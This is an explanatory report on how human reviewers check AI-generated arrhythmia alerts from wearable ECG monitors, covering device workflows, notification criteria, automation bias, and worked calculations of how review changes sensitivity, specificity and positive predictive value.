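# Clinician approval of AI-generated heart alerts from wearable ECG monitors

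## Wearable heart monitors, their alerts and the people who check them

A wearable heart monitor records the heartbeat during daily life, often for days or weeks. Most of these monitors record an electrocardiogram (ECG), a tracing of the heart's electrical activity. Reading two weeks of tracing in full would take too long, so software searches it for stretches that look like a rhythm disorder and raises an alert when it finds one. Because the software makes mistakes, many monitoring programmes require an alert to pass a human check, called an approval step, before it goes to the treating clinician or the patient. The person who performs the check, called the reviewer, may be an ECG technician, a nurse or a physician.

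The 2023 US guideline on atrial fibrillation, the disorder that most of these devices look for, recommends that a clinician make any first diagnosis by looking at the tracing, whatever device recorded it, because the accuracy of the algorithms varies (Joglar and colleagues). Once a patient has been diagnosed, the guideline allows the use of the software's own estimate of how often episodes occur and how long they last, with periodic review, partly because staff often cannot read every strip.

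Alerts from wearable heart monitors are handled in three ways that look similar but have very unequal evidence behind them. A technician at a monitoring company may screen events and forward some of them to a physician, a physician may read an alert and approve a message to the patient, or a watch may alert its wearer directly. Much of the evidence on human review concerns technicians who screen for physicians. On direct watch alerts, *Do We Still Need Conventional Holter ECGs* (Stump, Brügger and Badertscher, 2026) describes industry-sponsored studies with more than 200,000 participants. Few studies directly test physician approval before the patient is notified, so most of what can be said about it is inferred from technician screening, implanted monitors, hospital alarms and drug-safety alerts.

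### Electrical and optical sensors

Each heartbeat sends a wave of electrical activity through the heart muscle, and the body conducts the resulting current to the skin. Two electrodes on the skin measure the voltage between two points, giving one view of the heart, which cardiologists call a lead. A hospital ECG uses ten electrodes to produce twelve leads. A watch has two metal contacts, one against the wrist and one for a finger of the other hand. These record lead I, the voltage between the right and left arms (Smith and Maisrikrod, *Wearable Electrocardiogram Technology*, 2025). The recording usually lasts about 30 seconds. For each beat, it shows a small P wave when the atria (the upper chambers) activate, a tall QRS complex when the ventricles (the lower, pumping chambers) activate, and a T wave as the ventricles recover.

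A single lead can miss some heart abnormalities. The usual sign of right bundle branch block, a conduction block on the right side of the heart, may not be visible in lead I, and a reader who suspects electrical noise has no second lead to compare. Atrial flutter, a fast and fairly regular circuit in the atria, makes only small waves in lead I, and Stump and colleagues cite a study in which the automated reading caught 25% of cases. In work that Smith and Maisrikrod review, moving one electrode from the left hand to the left leg raised the share of flutter detected from 27.3% to 72.7%.

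The optical sensor in a watch instead shines light into the skin and measures how much comes back, which changes as each pulse of blood passes. This technique, called photoplethysmography, produces a waveform with one hump for each pulse that reaches the wrist. The software can tell from the spacing of the humps whether the pulse is regular. The waveform does not show P waves or the width of QRS complexes, so the software has little information about where in the heart a beat began. Movement degrades the signal, and so can the colour and texture of the skin, according to *Wearable Arrhythmia Detection*, a 2026 review.

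The optical sensor's great advantage is that the wearer doesn't have to do anything, but some watches don't use it continuously. *Leveraging Apple Watch for Cardiovascular Care*, an Apple-funded guide for clinicians by O'Quinn, Desai and colleagues, describes how the Apple Watch checks for an irregular pulse. The watch samples the pulse about every two hours if the wearer is still enough. After an irregular sample, it samples more often, and five or six irregular samples within 48 hours trigger a notification. Two regular samples before that point reset the process. A short episode can therefore pass without an alert.

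Whether physicians can diagnose from the optical signal alone is less settled than the guidelines suggest. Joglar and colleagues consider the signal too unreliable for a diagnosis and treat it as a prompt to record an ECG. Yet *Accuracy of Physicians Interpreting Photoplethysmography and Electrocardiography Tracings to Detect Atrial Fibrillation* found that physicians did no better with a single-lead ECG than with the optical waveform plus plots of the intervals between pulses. The investigators caution that a wider mix of rhythms in ordinary practice could change the result, which is a serious caveat because many things make a pulse irregular. A case report, *Sustained Monomorphic Ventricular Tachycardia Accurately Detected by Wearable Technology*, cites a study of the Apple Watch's irregular-pulse algorithm in which 119 of 297 participants had some arrhythmia other than atrial fibrillation,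 including extra beats and heart block.

### The rhythms and their urgency

In a normal beat the impulse starts in the sinus node, crosses the atria, passes through the atrioventricular node and reaches the ventricles; the result is sinus rhythm. The disorders that matter most for alerts are these:

- Atrial fibrillation is uncoordinated electrical activity in the atria, which then barely contract; the tracing has no distinct P waves and the beats usually come at irregular intervals.
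- Supraventricular tachycardia is a fast rhythm, usually regular, that arises above the ventricles. (Atrial fibrillation belongs to the same family, but clinicians normally name it separately.)
- Ventricular tachycardia is a fast rhythm that arises in the ventricles, and clinicians call it sustained when it lasts longer than 30 seconds.
- A pause is a gap of several seconds between beats, and asystole is the absence of any ventricular beat at all.
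- Atrioventricular block is a delay or failure of the impulse on its way from the atria to the ventricles; in complete, or third-degree, block none gets through.

Sustained ventricular tachycardia and asystole are emergencies in which minutes count. A registry of patients with wearable defibrillators, *Protected risk stratification with the wearable cardioverter-defibrillator*, classed sustained ventricular tachycardia as potentially life-threatening, along with ventricular fibrillation, a chaotic rhythm in which the heart pumps almost no blood. It classed atrial fibrillation, supraventricular tachycardia and shorter runs of ventricular tachycardia as non-life-threatening, and put asystole and very slow rhythms in a separate category. Complete atrioventricular block and long pauses usually call for action the same day, or immediately if the patient has fainted. Newly found atrial fibrillation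 in someone who feels well can generally wait some days, because the main danger is a stroke over the following months and years. A brief supraventricular tachycardia that has stopped can usually wait too. Chest pain, breathlessness or fainting makes any of these rhythms urgent.

The deadline for reporting also depends on what the monitoring is for. The protocol of a stroke trial, *Multicentre, national, investigator-initiated, randomised, parallel-group, register-based superiority trial*, gives ECG readers one working day to report atrial fibrillation but three for ventricular tachycardia, pauses over three seconds and the more serious atrioventricular blocks. The findings with the longer deadline can be more dangerous, but the readers work from 14-day recordings after upload, when an event may be many days old, and atrial fibrillation is the finding most likely to change treatment after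 a stroke. The readers may act sooner if they think it necessary.

Patients with the same abnormal rhythm can also have very different risks of stroke. AHRQ, the US Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality, contrasts a young man with atrial fibrillation and no other risk factors, whose yearly risk of stroke is about 0.2%, with an older woman who has every risk factor and a yearly risk above 10%. A watch may advise both to talk to a doctor. A technician who has only the tracing mostly cannot tell them apart the way a reviewer with the medical record can.

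### Four kinds of device and who sees their output first

After a recording, a consumer watch or handheld ECG device typically shows its owner "sinus rhythm", "atrial fibrillation" or "inconclusive". A clinician becomes involved only if the owner sends the tracing or makes an appointment, and Smith and Maisrikrod point out that follow-up is not guaranteed. O'Quinn and colleagues advise against relying on the watch when clinicians need real-time data or are investigating a faint that the heart may have caused.

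Some services add a physician's review after the device has given its result. At the Basel Wearable Clinic, an online platform that Stump and colleagues describe, patients upload their own tracings, an arrhythmia specialist reads them, and the patient receives a report with recommendations. This is close to a physician approving a message to a patient, except that the patient has usually already seen the device's result.

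A patch recorder is a small adhesive device that records continuously from the chest, commonly for up to 14 days and in some products for 30. The *2025 Japanese Heart Rhythm Society / Japanese Circulation Society Consensus Statement* (Ikeda, Ashihara and colleagues, 2025) describes a common arrangement in Japan in which a company posts the patch to the patient's home on a doctor's instruction, and the patient posts it back after the test. Where the company also does the analysis, its software and staff see the recording first, the doctor then receives a report, and the patient learns the results last. A patch that only stores its data cannot warn anyone while the patient is wearing it.

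Mobile cardiac telemetry, a prescribed wearable ECG service, closes that gap by sending suspected events to a monitoring centre while the patient wears the device. Staff at the centre, typically ECG technicians, look at the events first and pass on those that meet agreed criteria. The patients in *Impact of Emergent Physician Notifications from Mobile Cardiac Outpatient Telemetry*, a retrospective study at two US university practices, wore an adhesive chest patch paired to a smartphone with a cellular connection.

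The implantable cardiac monitor, also called an implantable loop recorder, is a small device under the skin that records and transmits suspected rhythm events. O'Quinn and colleagues estimate that it lasts two to six years. Its transmissions usually go to nurses or technicians in a hospital's device clinic, or to an outside company that screens them for the clinic. Stump and colleagues describe an elderly patient with repeated fainting who triggered the device when dizzy. The recording showed a pause of more than four seconds, and the clinicians called the patient and promptly arranged a pacemaker. Joglar and colleagues report that implanted monitors find more atrial fibrillation than external ones, probably because they record for so much longer. The longer recording also gives the software far more chances to raise a false alert.

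### Measures of accuracy

A reference standard, usually a panel of cardiologists or a fuller ECG that the patient wore at the same time, establishes the actual heart rhythm. Each alert is then classified as a true or false positive, and each absence of an alert as a true or false negative.

| | Disorder present | Disorder absent |
|---|---|---|
| Alert | True positive (TP) | False positive (FP) |
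| No alert | False negative (FN) | True negative (TN) |

Sensitivity is the share of true disorders that produce an alert, TP / (TP + FN). Specificity is the share of disorder-free cases that produce no alert, TN / (TN + FP). Positive predictive value (PPV) is the share of alerts that are true, TP / (TP + FP), and negative predictive value is the share of cases without an alert that are disorder-free, TN / (TN + FN). *Automatic Mobile Health Arrhythmia Monitoring for the Detection of Atrial Fibrillation* reports a trial of an ECG chest belt in which the algorithm reached a sensitivity of 100%, a specificity of 95.4%, a PPV of 94.8% and a negative predictive value of 100%. These figures imply that nearly half the participants had atrial fibrillation. The same algorithm would have a much lower PPV in a group where atrial fibrillation is rare.

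The belt's sensitivity also depended on what the investigators counted. It was 100% when they counted people and 98.5% when they counted stretches of recording.

Many studies collect only some of the data needed to measure an algorithm's accuracy. In the Apple Heart Study and the Huawei study, participants received a confirmatory ECG only if the optical algorithm had flagged them. The investigators could calculate a PPV, 84% for Apple and 91.6% for Huawei, but Stump and colleagues note that the design ruled out any estimate of sensitivity or specificity, since nobody had checked the people without alerts. An approval step has the same limitation, because a reviewer who sees only alerts learns nothing about the events that the software missed.

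"Inconclusive" results fit none of the four cells. In a comparison of five consumer devices that Stump and colleagues cite, between 17% and 26% of tracings were inconclusive, although cardiologists could read 95% of those. Excluding inconclusive tracings makes a device look more accurate than counting them as failures does. Accuracy also differs between rhythms. The American College of Cardiology's *Smartwatches and Atrial Fibrillation* (2024) rates consumer devices as very sensitive and specific for atrial fibrillation, but their specificity for disorders with a regular beat as very poor.

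### What reviewers do with an alert

In the literature, "verification" sometimes means examining an alert and sometimes means agreeing with it, so it helps to separate two rates. The verification rate is the share of alerts that a person examines before they are passed on. The confirmation rate is the share of examined alerts that the reviewer or an expert panel judges correct. If software raises 1,000 alerts and technicians examine 400 and judge 300 of those correct, the verification rate is 40% and the confirmation rate is 75%. If a company advertised these alerts as "75% verified", customers would not know that 600 were never examined.

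An override is a reviewer's rejection or change of the algorithm's finding, whether or not the reviewer is right. In one of the Basel cases, a Samsung watch labelled a symptom-free owner's tracing as atrial fibrillation. The reviewer at the clinic correctly overrode this after finding sinus rhythm with one extra ventricular beat, which spared the owner needless tests or treatment. In the literature on drug-safety alerts, an override means that a prescriber closes a warning and carries on with the order, so override rates from that field are not comparable with those from ECG review.

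Rubber-stamping is approving an alert without checking it in a way that could have led to its rejection. It lets false alerts through, so the approval step adds delay and an appearance of safety without improving accuracy. Reflex dismissal is rejecting or ignoring an alert without examining it, which leaves real heart events without follow-up. Both are hard to spot in a log of decisions, where a careless approval looks the same as a careful one.

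Automation bias is the tendency to accept a computer's output over one's own reading or contrary evidence. A reviewer with this bias can study the tracing carefully and still approve the label "atrial fibrillation" despite seeing P waves, which are evidence against it, so telling them to look harder may not help. Alert fatigue is a decline in attention or response to alerts because they are numerous, repetitive or often false. Tired reviewers often dismiss alerts without checking them, but if approving takes one click and rejecting requires a written reason, they may well approve them without checking instead.

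## How an approval step works, from recording to message

The approval step is easiest to follow in mobile cardiac telemetry, because the companies that run these services publish manuals, patient guides and order forms. Suppose that a 70-year-old man is wearing a Zio AT, a chest patch made by the US company iRhythm. At nine o'clock on a Friday evening his heart beats irregularly at about 110 beats per minute for two minutes, and he feels nothing. The suspected atrial fibrillation has to pass through these stages before he hears about it:

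| Stage | What goes in | What comes out | Who is responsible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | The continuous ECG | A short strip containing the suspected event | The manufacturer, which sets the thresholds |
| Transmission | The strip | The same strip on the company's server | Mostly the patient, who has to keep the transmitter close and within mobile coverage |
| Second analysis | The strip | A suggested rhythm and heart rate | The manufacturer |
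| Queue | Analysed strips from many patients | An order in which technicians read them | The monitoring centre |
| Examination | The strip and the software's suggestion | A written finding | The ECG technician |
| Comparison with the criteria | The finding | A decision to phone the physician or only send a report | The technician, using criteria that the physician has accepted |
| Notification | A finding that meets the criteria | A call or report to the physician's office | The monitoring centre |
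| Decision | The report and the patient's history | A message to the patient, or none | The physician |

### From the patch to the server

The physician's office has to register the patient online before the patient activates the patch, and the registration also serves as the prescription. According to iRhythm's *Zio AT Safety Information*, activating the patch before registration will delay notifications of serious rhythms.

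iRhythm's *Clinical Reference Manual* lists how long each rhythm must last before the patch sends a strip on its own. Sixty seconds is enough for a first episode of atrial fibrillation. Ventricular tachycardia needs 30 seconds at 120 beats per minute or faster, or 10 seconds at 150 or faster, and a single pause needs four seconds. The man's two minutes therefore trigger a transmission. If the episode had lasted 50 seconds, the patch would have recorded it without sending it. The technicians would then have found it only after he posted the patch back, unless he had pressed the button that patients use to mark symptoms.

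After a technician first confirms atrial fibrillation, the patch sends further strips of it only when the heart rate is very slow or very fast, plus one strip on any later day when the rhythm returns for at least 30 seconds, according to iRhythm's *Zio ECG Utilization Software (ZEUS) Instructions for Use*. This spares technicians from reviewing many strips that would add no new information. But if a technician wrongly confirms atrial fibrillation on the second day, and it actually begins on the fifth at an ordinary heart rate, the centre will receive at most one strip of it a day.

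The patch sends the strip by Bluetooth to a gateway, a small transmitter that forwards it over the mobile phone network. The patch and gateway have to stay within ten feet of each other. If the man has left the gateway in another room, the patch stores the strip until he is back in range, so an alert can already be hours late when it reaches the monitoring centre. The patch also stops sending automatic alerts after the first 500, and any later events appear only in the final report.

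On the server, a second algorithm labels the beats and the rhythm and measures the heart rate. iRhythm trained its algorithms on recordings that its technicians had reviewed. The software may therefore have learned some mistakes that technicians tend to make, and technicians are less likely to catch those.

The labelled strip then joins a queue. If the centre reads strips in order of arrival, a run of ventricular tachycardia may wait behind routine atrial fibrillation. Reading the most urgent labels first avoids this, but it delays any ventricular tachycardia that the software has mistaken for something milder.

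### From the technician to the patient

At iRhythm, a certified cardiographic technician examines the 90-second strip and writes a report containing the strip, enlarged sections of it, and preliminary findings. Philips, which runs a competing service, says its technicians review every report, including urgent ones. iRhythm's daily report includes the algorithm's estimate of how much of the day the patient spent in atrial fibrillation. A person checks that estimate only for the final report, after the patient has stopped wearing the patch.

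The technician next compares the finding with the notification criteria, a list of the rhythms, rates and durations that call for contacting the physician. Physicians who order from VirtuOx, another US monitoring company, confirm on the order form that they have read and accepted its criteria (VirtuOx (2025)). VirtuOx's *Cardiac Testing Notification Criteria* (2024) lists them and lets the physician choose whether the company may leave a voicemail instead of speaking to someone. A physician who wants different thresholds has to ask in writing, and the change takes effect only when VirtuOx acknowledges it. Many physicians probably accept the standard criteria, in which case the company in practice decides which findings they hear about.

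These lists follow no single standard. University of Toledo Medical Center's *Notifications of Nursing Personnel by RCMS of telemetry Issues and Patient Arrythmias* (2025), a guideline for hospital telemetry, requires technicians to phone the nurse immediately about ventricular tachycardia that lasts longer than 10 seconds. The alert list of ARIC, a long-running US study of heart disease, includes a fast rhythm with wide QRS complexes only if it lasts more than 30 seconds. A 15-second run would therefore prompt an immediate call in the hospital but fall short of ARIC's threshold. The difference is reasonable because hospital patients are sicker and have a nurse nearby, but it means that "no reportable events" can describe quite different recordings.

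If the man's physician has agreed that new atrial fibrillation can wait for office hours, the report reaches the office on Monday morning. The physician then decides whether the finding is right, whether it matters for this patient, and what to tell him. The monitoring company normally doesn't discuss findings with the patient. Philips tells patients in its *Patient education guide* that it will not contact them about heart findings unless their physician has specifically instructed it to.

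Physicians seem to act on the most urgent notifications. Philips' *Get insights powered by our SmartDetect algorithm* reports that 87% of emergent notifications led to a phone call, an office visit or a hospital visit. This is a company's marketing claim, and a false finding can prompt a phone call as easily as a true one.

### Three other arrangements

A watch that alerts its wearer directly has no queue, reviewer or notification criteria. The wearer receives the algorithm's output as the message and is responsible for what happens next. Nobody can withhold a true alert or stop a false one, and any human check comes afterwards. In the Apple Heart Study, participants who were notified wore an ECG patch, supplied by Philips BioTel Heart, for up to seven days. This later check is an imperfect test of the alert, because a week of normal tracing doesn't prove that the earlier rhythm was normal.

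In a November 2026 press release, AliveCor, which makes handheld ECG devices, and PulseAI, a software company in Belfast, announced a service that adds a specialist whom the user can consult (AliveCor, 2026). Subscribers to AliveCor's app will be able to have PulseAI's software label ECGs from an Apple, Samsung, Fitbit or Withings watch. The companies plan to launch the service in the first half of 2027 and say that it will help to turn these recordings into consultations and "specialist overreads", which are readings by a specialist after the software's own. AliveCor does not specify what type of specialist will read the ECGs, how long a reading will take or what happens if nobody completes it. As described, the specialist's reading is an extra service, and the software's labels do not all require one.

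The same release cites a study of 296 people in which PulseAI's software produced 92% fewer inconclusive results than Apple's. AliveCor presents this as relief for clinicians, who often have to read inconclusive tracings themselves, but that depends on the new labels being right. An inconclusive result prompts a human to look at the tracing, while a user wrongly told "sinus rhythm" has little reason to ask for a review. The release reports better sensitivity for atrial fibrillation but gives no figure for specificity.

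*A Novel end-to-end Digital Health System Using Deep Learning-based ECG Analysis* (Kontou, Miroshnikova and colleagues, 2026) describes AI-HEART, a platform from Cyprus that makes a clinician's review part of producing the report. The software first analyses the uploaded recording, which can last up to several days, and the case then appears on a clinician's worklist with a summary of the main findings. The clinician opens the case, looks at the tracing and the sections the software has highlighted, and confirms, modifies or rejects each suggestion before finalising the report. A log records who viewed or edited the case and when, which could help identify reports that were signed off too quickly for a proper review.

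The published tests of AI-HEART measure the algorithm alone, so they don't show whether clinicians catch its errors. Its sensitivity was 97.3% for atrial fibrillation and 83.3% for complete atrioventricular block, and the rhythm categories in the tests did not include ventricular tachycardia. Because the platform receives recordings by upload, it is better suited to reviewing completed recordings than to emergencies. The developers plan to use clinicians' edits to improve the model. That is sensible when the edits are careful, but a clinician who approves a wrong label without checking it may help train the next version to repeat the error.

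### Design choices and the errors they invite

**Who reviews.** Technicians can staff a centre day and night, and unlike most physicians, they read ECGs all day. The Mayo Clinic runs its own 24-hour monitoring service and requires its technicians to become certified within one or two years. A physician on the clinic's podcast argued that its technicians probably read ECGs better than most physicians do.

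Technicians miss many arrhythmias when they search whole recordings. *Artificial intelligence for direct-to-physician reporting of ambulatory electrocardiography* (Johnson, Zadrozniak and colleagues, 2025) compared 167 certified technicians with an AI model on recordings from 14,606 patients, using panels of cardiologists as the reference standard. The technicians' sensitivity for critical arrhythmias was 80.3%, against 98.6% for the model. The technicians raised fewer false findings, about one in every 14 recordings against the model's one in every six. The paper, some of whose authors work for the company behind the model, concludes that the model could safely replace the technicians and report directly to physicians. Physicians would then have to reject the false alerts themselves, and they have less time to do so. The study also doesn't measure how well technicians judge single flagged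 strips, which is easier than searching two weeks of tracing.

A physician who has the medical record can read the alert and decide on treatment in the same sitting. But physicians read alerts between other duties, which delays review and tempts them to approve quickly.

**When the reviewer sees the AI's label.** In iRhythm's portal, the physician opens a report that already contains preliminary findings, and the options include "Agree with Findings". AI-HEART's worklist also shows the software's summary before the clinician opens the tracing. Showing the label first saves time and directs the reader to the relevant seconds. It also makes automation bias more likely and, where agreeing is quicker than disagreeing, encourages reviewers to approve findings without checking them.

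iRhythm's *Sources* claims, from the company's own 2021 data, that 99% of physicians agree with its final reports. Accurate reports would produce that figure, and so would physicians who click "agree" without much thought. The figure also concerns reports at the end of monitoring, so it is not a confirmation rate for alerts.

Alternatively, the reviewer can write down a rhythm before seeing the software's label. This takes longer, and a reviewer who misreads the strip may defend the mistake after seeing the label. The main advantage is that the service can record disagreements before the label influences the reviewer, and so learn how often its reviewers and software differ. The reviewer can never be fully independent, though, because an alert already reveals that the software found something.

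**What else the reviewer sees.** iRhythm's reports during monitoring show the patient's date of birth, gender and main reason for monitoring next to the strip. A physician who wants more of the tracing can phone the company to have it retrieved from the patch, although this may fail late in the wear period when the battery is low. Hospital technicians can see much more. Cleveland Clinic's *Advanced technology and innovative staffing push the envelope in cardiac monitoring* describes a system in which a high risk score turns the patient's tile on the screen red, and the technician then opens the live ECG, trends in vital signs and laboratory results.

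Context helps most with urgency, since the same fast rhythm is more alarming in someone whose blood pressure is falling. But it can mislead a reviewer about the rhythm. A reviewer who has read that the patient has atrial fibrillation is more likely to see it in any noisy, irregular strip. Reading the strip before the history would reduce that risk, but take a few seconds longer.

In telemetry, a technician reads events before a physician does. If the technician dismisses an event and leaves it out of what the physician receives, only the technician has read it. The physician also sees the technician's written finding, so the second reading isn't independent of the first. Requiring two people to approve every alert removes more false alerts than requiring one, but it also removes more true ones, because either person can reject a true alert by mistake.

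Independent double reading is more common in research. When clinicians labelled the recordings used to develop AI-HEART, two of them read some separately and settled disagreements by consensus. That works for a dataset but would be slow for an overnight alert. A service could instead let either reader release an alert about a dangerous rhythm and require both to approve less urgent alerts.

The reviewer's time limit should depend on how much harm a delay could do. A long limit can delay the response to dangerous events, but a very short one pushes reviewers towards approving whatever the software suggests. The University of Toledo (2022) set limits on this basis for its hospital telemetry. Technicians report sustained ventricular tachycardia and asystole to the nurses immediately on a dedicated red phone, other red alarms within 10 minutes, and new yellow alarms within 30 minutes.

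A promise to phone within 15 minutes of the technician's finding does not cover the time a recording spends in transmission and in the queue, where most of the delay may occur. iRhythm warns that its reporting is too slow for life-threatening rhythms such as ventricular fibrillation, and that physicians should not use the device for patients with a known history of such rhythms. The FDA (2024), the US regulator of medical devices, likewise cleared the Zio AT only for patients who are not in critical care.

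### When nobody answers in time

A reviewer may leave a strip unread, or a physician's office may not answer the phone. The service can then hold the alert until someone responds, release it to the patient without approval, or escalate it to another person.

Alerts are often held outside office hours. If VirtuOx's first attempts to reach the physician after hours fail, the company follows up on the next business day. For implanted monitors, under Abbott's *Taking Control of Your ICM Data Burden*, a clinic can choose to receive red alerts, yellow alerts, both or none after hours, and a clinic that chooses none holds every alert until morning. At the University of Toledo, hospital staff instead call the cardiologist on duty when an outpatient's heart test gives a worrying result and the physician's office is closed. If the patient won't wait, staff must keep trying to notify the patient's physician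 until they succeed.

Holding the alert over the weekend is reasonable for the man with suspected atrial fibrillation, because he feels well and his risk of a stroke over two days is small. Waking an on-call cardiologist would gain him almost nothing and would make that cardiologist less attentive to the next call. The main danger is that Monday's follow-up also fails and the alert stays on hold without anyone noticing. The service therefore needs a deadline, perhaps the end of the next working day, after which the alert goes to a named colleague of the physician. If that fails too, telling the man that he has an unconfirmed finding and should see a doctor is better than letting the alert disappear. A false alarm may worry him, but a doctor can usually identify one with an ordinary ECG and a look at the original strip.

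Sustained ventricular tachycardia is different because he could lose consciousness within minutes, so the alert can't wait until the next business day. Sending it to him automatically would be faster, but he may be unable to read it, and it may well be wrong. In the study by Johnson and colleagues, only 27.2% of the model's detections of ventricular tachycardia lasting at least 10 seconds were correct, compared with 67.7% of the technicians'. If a service released alerts of that quality without a human check, nearly three in four would falsely tell someone that they might be in mortal danger.

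Escalation is the best default here, provided that the steps overlap. A technician who sees a convincing strip can phone the patient while a colleague phones the on-call physician. If the patient answers and sounds well, there is time to look more closely at the tracing. If the patient is faint or doesn't answer, the technician can send an ambulance without waiting for the physician. Under VirtuOx's form, the company likewise dispatches emergency services first, if necessary, and then notifies the physician. At a company with a policy like Philips', the technician may phone the patient about a heart finding only on the physician's instruction, so the physician has to give that instruction before monitoring starts.

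## The arithmetic of alert thresholds and human review

With an approval step, the software tests every recording, and the reviewer then tests only those it flagged. An arrhythmia is reported to the physician or patient only if the software flags it and the reviewer approves the flag, so a mistake by either one leaves it unreported. A false alert reaches them only if both make a mistake.

### Combined accuracy

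Write Se for sensitivity and Sp for specificity. If the software and the reviewer make their mistakes independently of each other, the probabilities multiply:

- Overall sensitivity = Se(AI) × Se(reviewer)
- Overall specificity = 1 − (1 − Sp(AI)) × (1 − Sp(reviewer))

If Sp is a test's specificity, 1 − Sp is the share of disorder-free recordings that the test wrongly accepts as abnormal. Multiplying the AI's share by the clinician's gives the share of disorder-free recordings that both accept and that go out as false alerts.

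Böttcher, D'Orsogna and Chou (2025), in *Aggregating multiple test results to improve medical decision-making*, derive these formulas for medical tests in general and show that two tests combined in this way are never more sensitive than either test alone. The reviewer can remove false alerts but cannot recover events that the software missed, because those recordings never reach the reviewer. If the software catches only 25% of atrial flutter, as in the study that Stump and colleagues cite, three quarters of the flutter will go unreported even with a perfect reviewer.

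It therefore makes sense to use a sensitive test first and a specific one second. *Time for a diagnostic sea-change*, an article on tests for tropical diseases, describes this order as typical. A monitoring company can follow it by setting a low alert threshold, so that the software flags anything faintly suspicious, and having reviewers sort the flags. The reviewers then have many more flags to read.

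### A worked example

In a hypothetical example, a service receives 10,000 recordings, of which 200 (2%) contain the arrhythmia. The software has a sensitivity of 98% and a specificity of 95%, so it flags 196 of the 200 abnormal recordings and 490 of the 9,800 normal ones. Only 196 of the 686 flags are correct, a positive predictive value (PPV) of 28.6%.

A reviewer with a sensitivity of 95% and a specificity of 90% then examines every flag. The reviewer approves about 186 of the true flags and 49 of the false ones, which raises the PPV to 79% and the overall specificity to 99.5%. Overall sensitivity falls to 93.1%. About 14 arrhythmias go unreported, because the software missed four and the reviewer rejected about ten. The review removes 441 false alerts, or about 45 for each true alert it rejects.

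Now suppose that the reviewer approves a random half of the flags without reading them. About 191 true and 270 false alerts get through. Sensitivity improves slightly because the reviewer no longer rejects true flags in the unread half, but more than half of the released alerts are now false.

If the reviewer instead dismisses half the flags unread, about 93 true and 25 false alerts get through. The service misses more than half of the arrhythmias, but its PPV is still 79%.

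| What the reviewer does | True alerts released | False alerts released | PPV | Overall sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No review, all flags released | 196 | 490 | 29% | 98% |
| Examines every flag | 186 | 49 | 79% | 93% |
| Approves half unread | 191 | 270 | 41% | 96% |
| Dismisses half unread | 93 | 25 | 79% | 47% |

Reflex dismissal can't be detected from the PPV of released alerts because random dismissal removes true and false alerts in the same proportion. If the reviewer examines a share *r* of the flags and dismisses the rest, the PPV is 186*r* / (186*r* + 49*r*), and *r* cancels out. A reviewer who dismissed 90% of flags unread would still have a PPV of 79%, and the physicians receiving the alerts would have no reason to complain. Real dismissals are probably not random. A reviewer who dismisses the messiest strips unread may well remove more false flags than true ones, which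 would raise the PPV while patients lost true alerts.

When a reviewer dismisses half the flags unread, the number of released alerts falls from 235 to 118, but a healthier group of patients could have the same effect. A better check is to have someone else read a sample of the rejected flags. About 2% of rejected flags are real arrhythmias when the reviewer examines every flag, compared with 18% when the reviewer dismisses half of all flags unread.

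### Shared errors

The example assumes that the reviewer is no more likely to misread a recording that the software misclassifies than any other recording. Böttcher and colleagues note that researchers often make this assumption because it simplifies the mathematics and manufacturers typically don't report whether the errors of different tests are related.

In ECG review, the software's errors and the reviewer's are probably not independent, because both read the same tracing. Electrical noise that hides the P waves from the algorithm also hides them from a technician, and frequent extra beats can make a normal rhythm look like atrial fibrillation to both. Automation bias makes shared errors more likely when the reviewer sees the software's label first.

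*Estimation of the sensitivity and specificity of two serum ELISAs*, a study of tests for an infection in sheep, gives the formulas for tests with related errors. Each formula gains a covariance term, which is zero if the errors are independent and positive if the two tests tend to fail on the same cases:

- Overall sensitivity = Se(AI) × Se(reviewer) + covariance among abnormal recordings
- Overall specificity = 1 − [(1 − Sp(AI)) × (1 − Sp(reviewer)) + covariance among normal recordings]

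Shared errors slightly raise sensitivity, because the software has already missed some of the arrhythmias that the reviewer would have rejected. But they can greatly reduce specificity. With a modest correlation of 0.25 in both groups, the service in the example releases about 188 true alerts and 209 false ones, and the PPV drops from 79% to 47%. In the worst case, the reviewer would accept every normal recording that the software had wrongly flagged, and the approval step would remove no false alerts.

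Data from bowel cancer testing show how wrong the independence assumption can be. *A review of methods for the analysis of diagnostic tests performed in sequence* (Fanshawe, Nicholson and colleagues, 2024) gives results for patients who took the same stool test twice. Among the 1,299 without cancer, 129 tested positive the first time and 111 the second. If the errors had been independent, about 11 people would have had two false positives, but 63 did. Repeating an identical test is an extreme case, and a technician and an algorithm presumably differ more than two runs of the same test. Even so, the data are a good reason to distrust any combined accuracy calculated by multiplying figures from separate studies.

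Measuring the reviewer's accuracy on flagged recordings makes the multiplication exact without assuming independence, because the reviewer's figures then include the effect of the difficult strips. In the correlated example, the reviewer correctly rejects 90% of all normal recordings but only 57% of the normal recordings that the software has flagged. Customers need the 57% figure, although a company that quotes 90% is telling the truth.

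### When the arrhythmia is rarer

Suppose the same software and reviewer, again with independent errors, handle 10,000 recordings from healthier people, of whom only 0.2% have the arrhythmia. The software flags about 20 abnormal recordings and 499 normal ones, giving a PPV of 3.8%. After review, about 19 true and 50 false alerts remain, and the PPV is 27%. Overall sensitivity and specificity have not changed, but most of the alerts the reviewer approved are now false.

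The reviewer approves 95% of true flags and 10% of false ones, so approval multiplies the odds that a flag is true by 9.5 at any prevalence. At 2% prevalence, the odds rise from 0.4 to 3.8, a PPV of 79%. At 0.2%, they rise from 0.04 to only 0.37. The reviewer would need a specificity of about 99% to reach a PPV of 79% at this lower prevalence.

The reviewer's workload is only about a quarter smaller in the healthier group, even though that group has 90% fewer true events. Böttcher and colleagues give the share of recordings that need a second look as prevalence × Se(AI) + (1 − prevalence) × (1 − Sp(AI)). This share is 6.9% in the base case and 5.2% in the healthier group, and it would be 5% if nobody had the arrhythmia. The reviewer therefore reads about 26 flags for each true one in the healthier group, compared with three or four in the base case.

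The share of flags that the reviewer approves also falls, from 34% to 13%, with no change in the quality of the software or the reviewer. Comparing two services' approval rates is therefore misleading if one monitors sicker patients.

### How likely an alert must be to justify sending it

No single PPV is good enough for every rhythm. Let B be the benefit of a true alert, meaning how much better off a patient with the arrhythmia is for having received it, and let H be the harm of a false one. If the probability that an alert is true is *p*, sending it brings an expected benefit of *p*B and an expected harm of (1 − *p*)H. Sending is worthwhile when the benefit is larger, which happens when *p* exceeds

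*p\** = H / (H + B)

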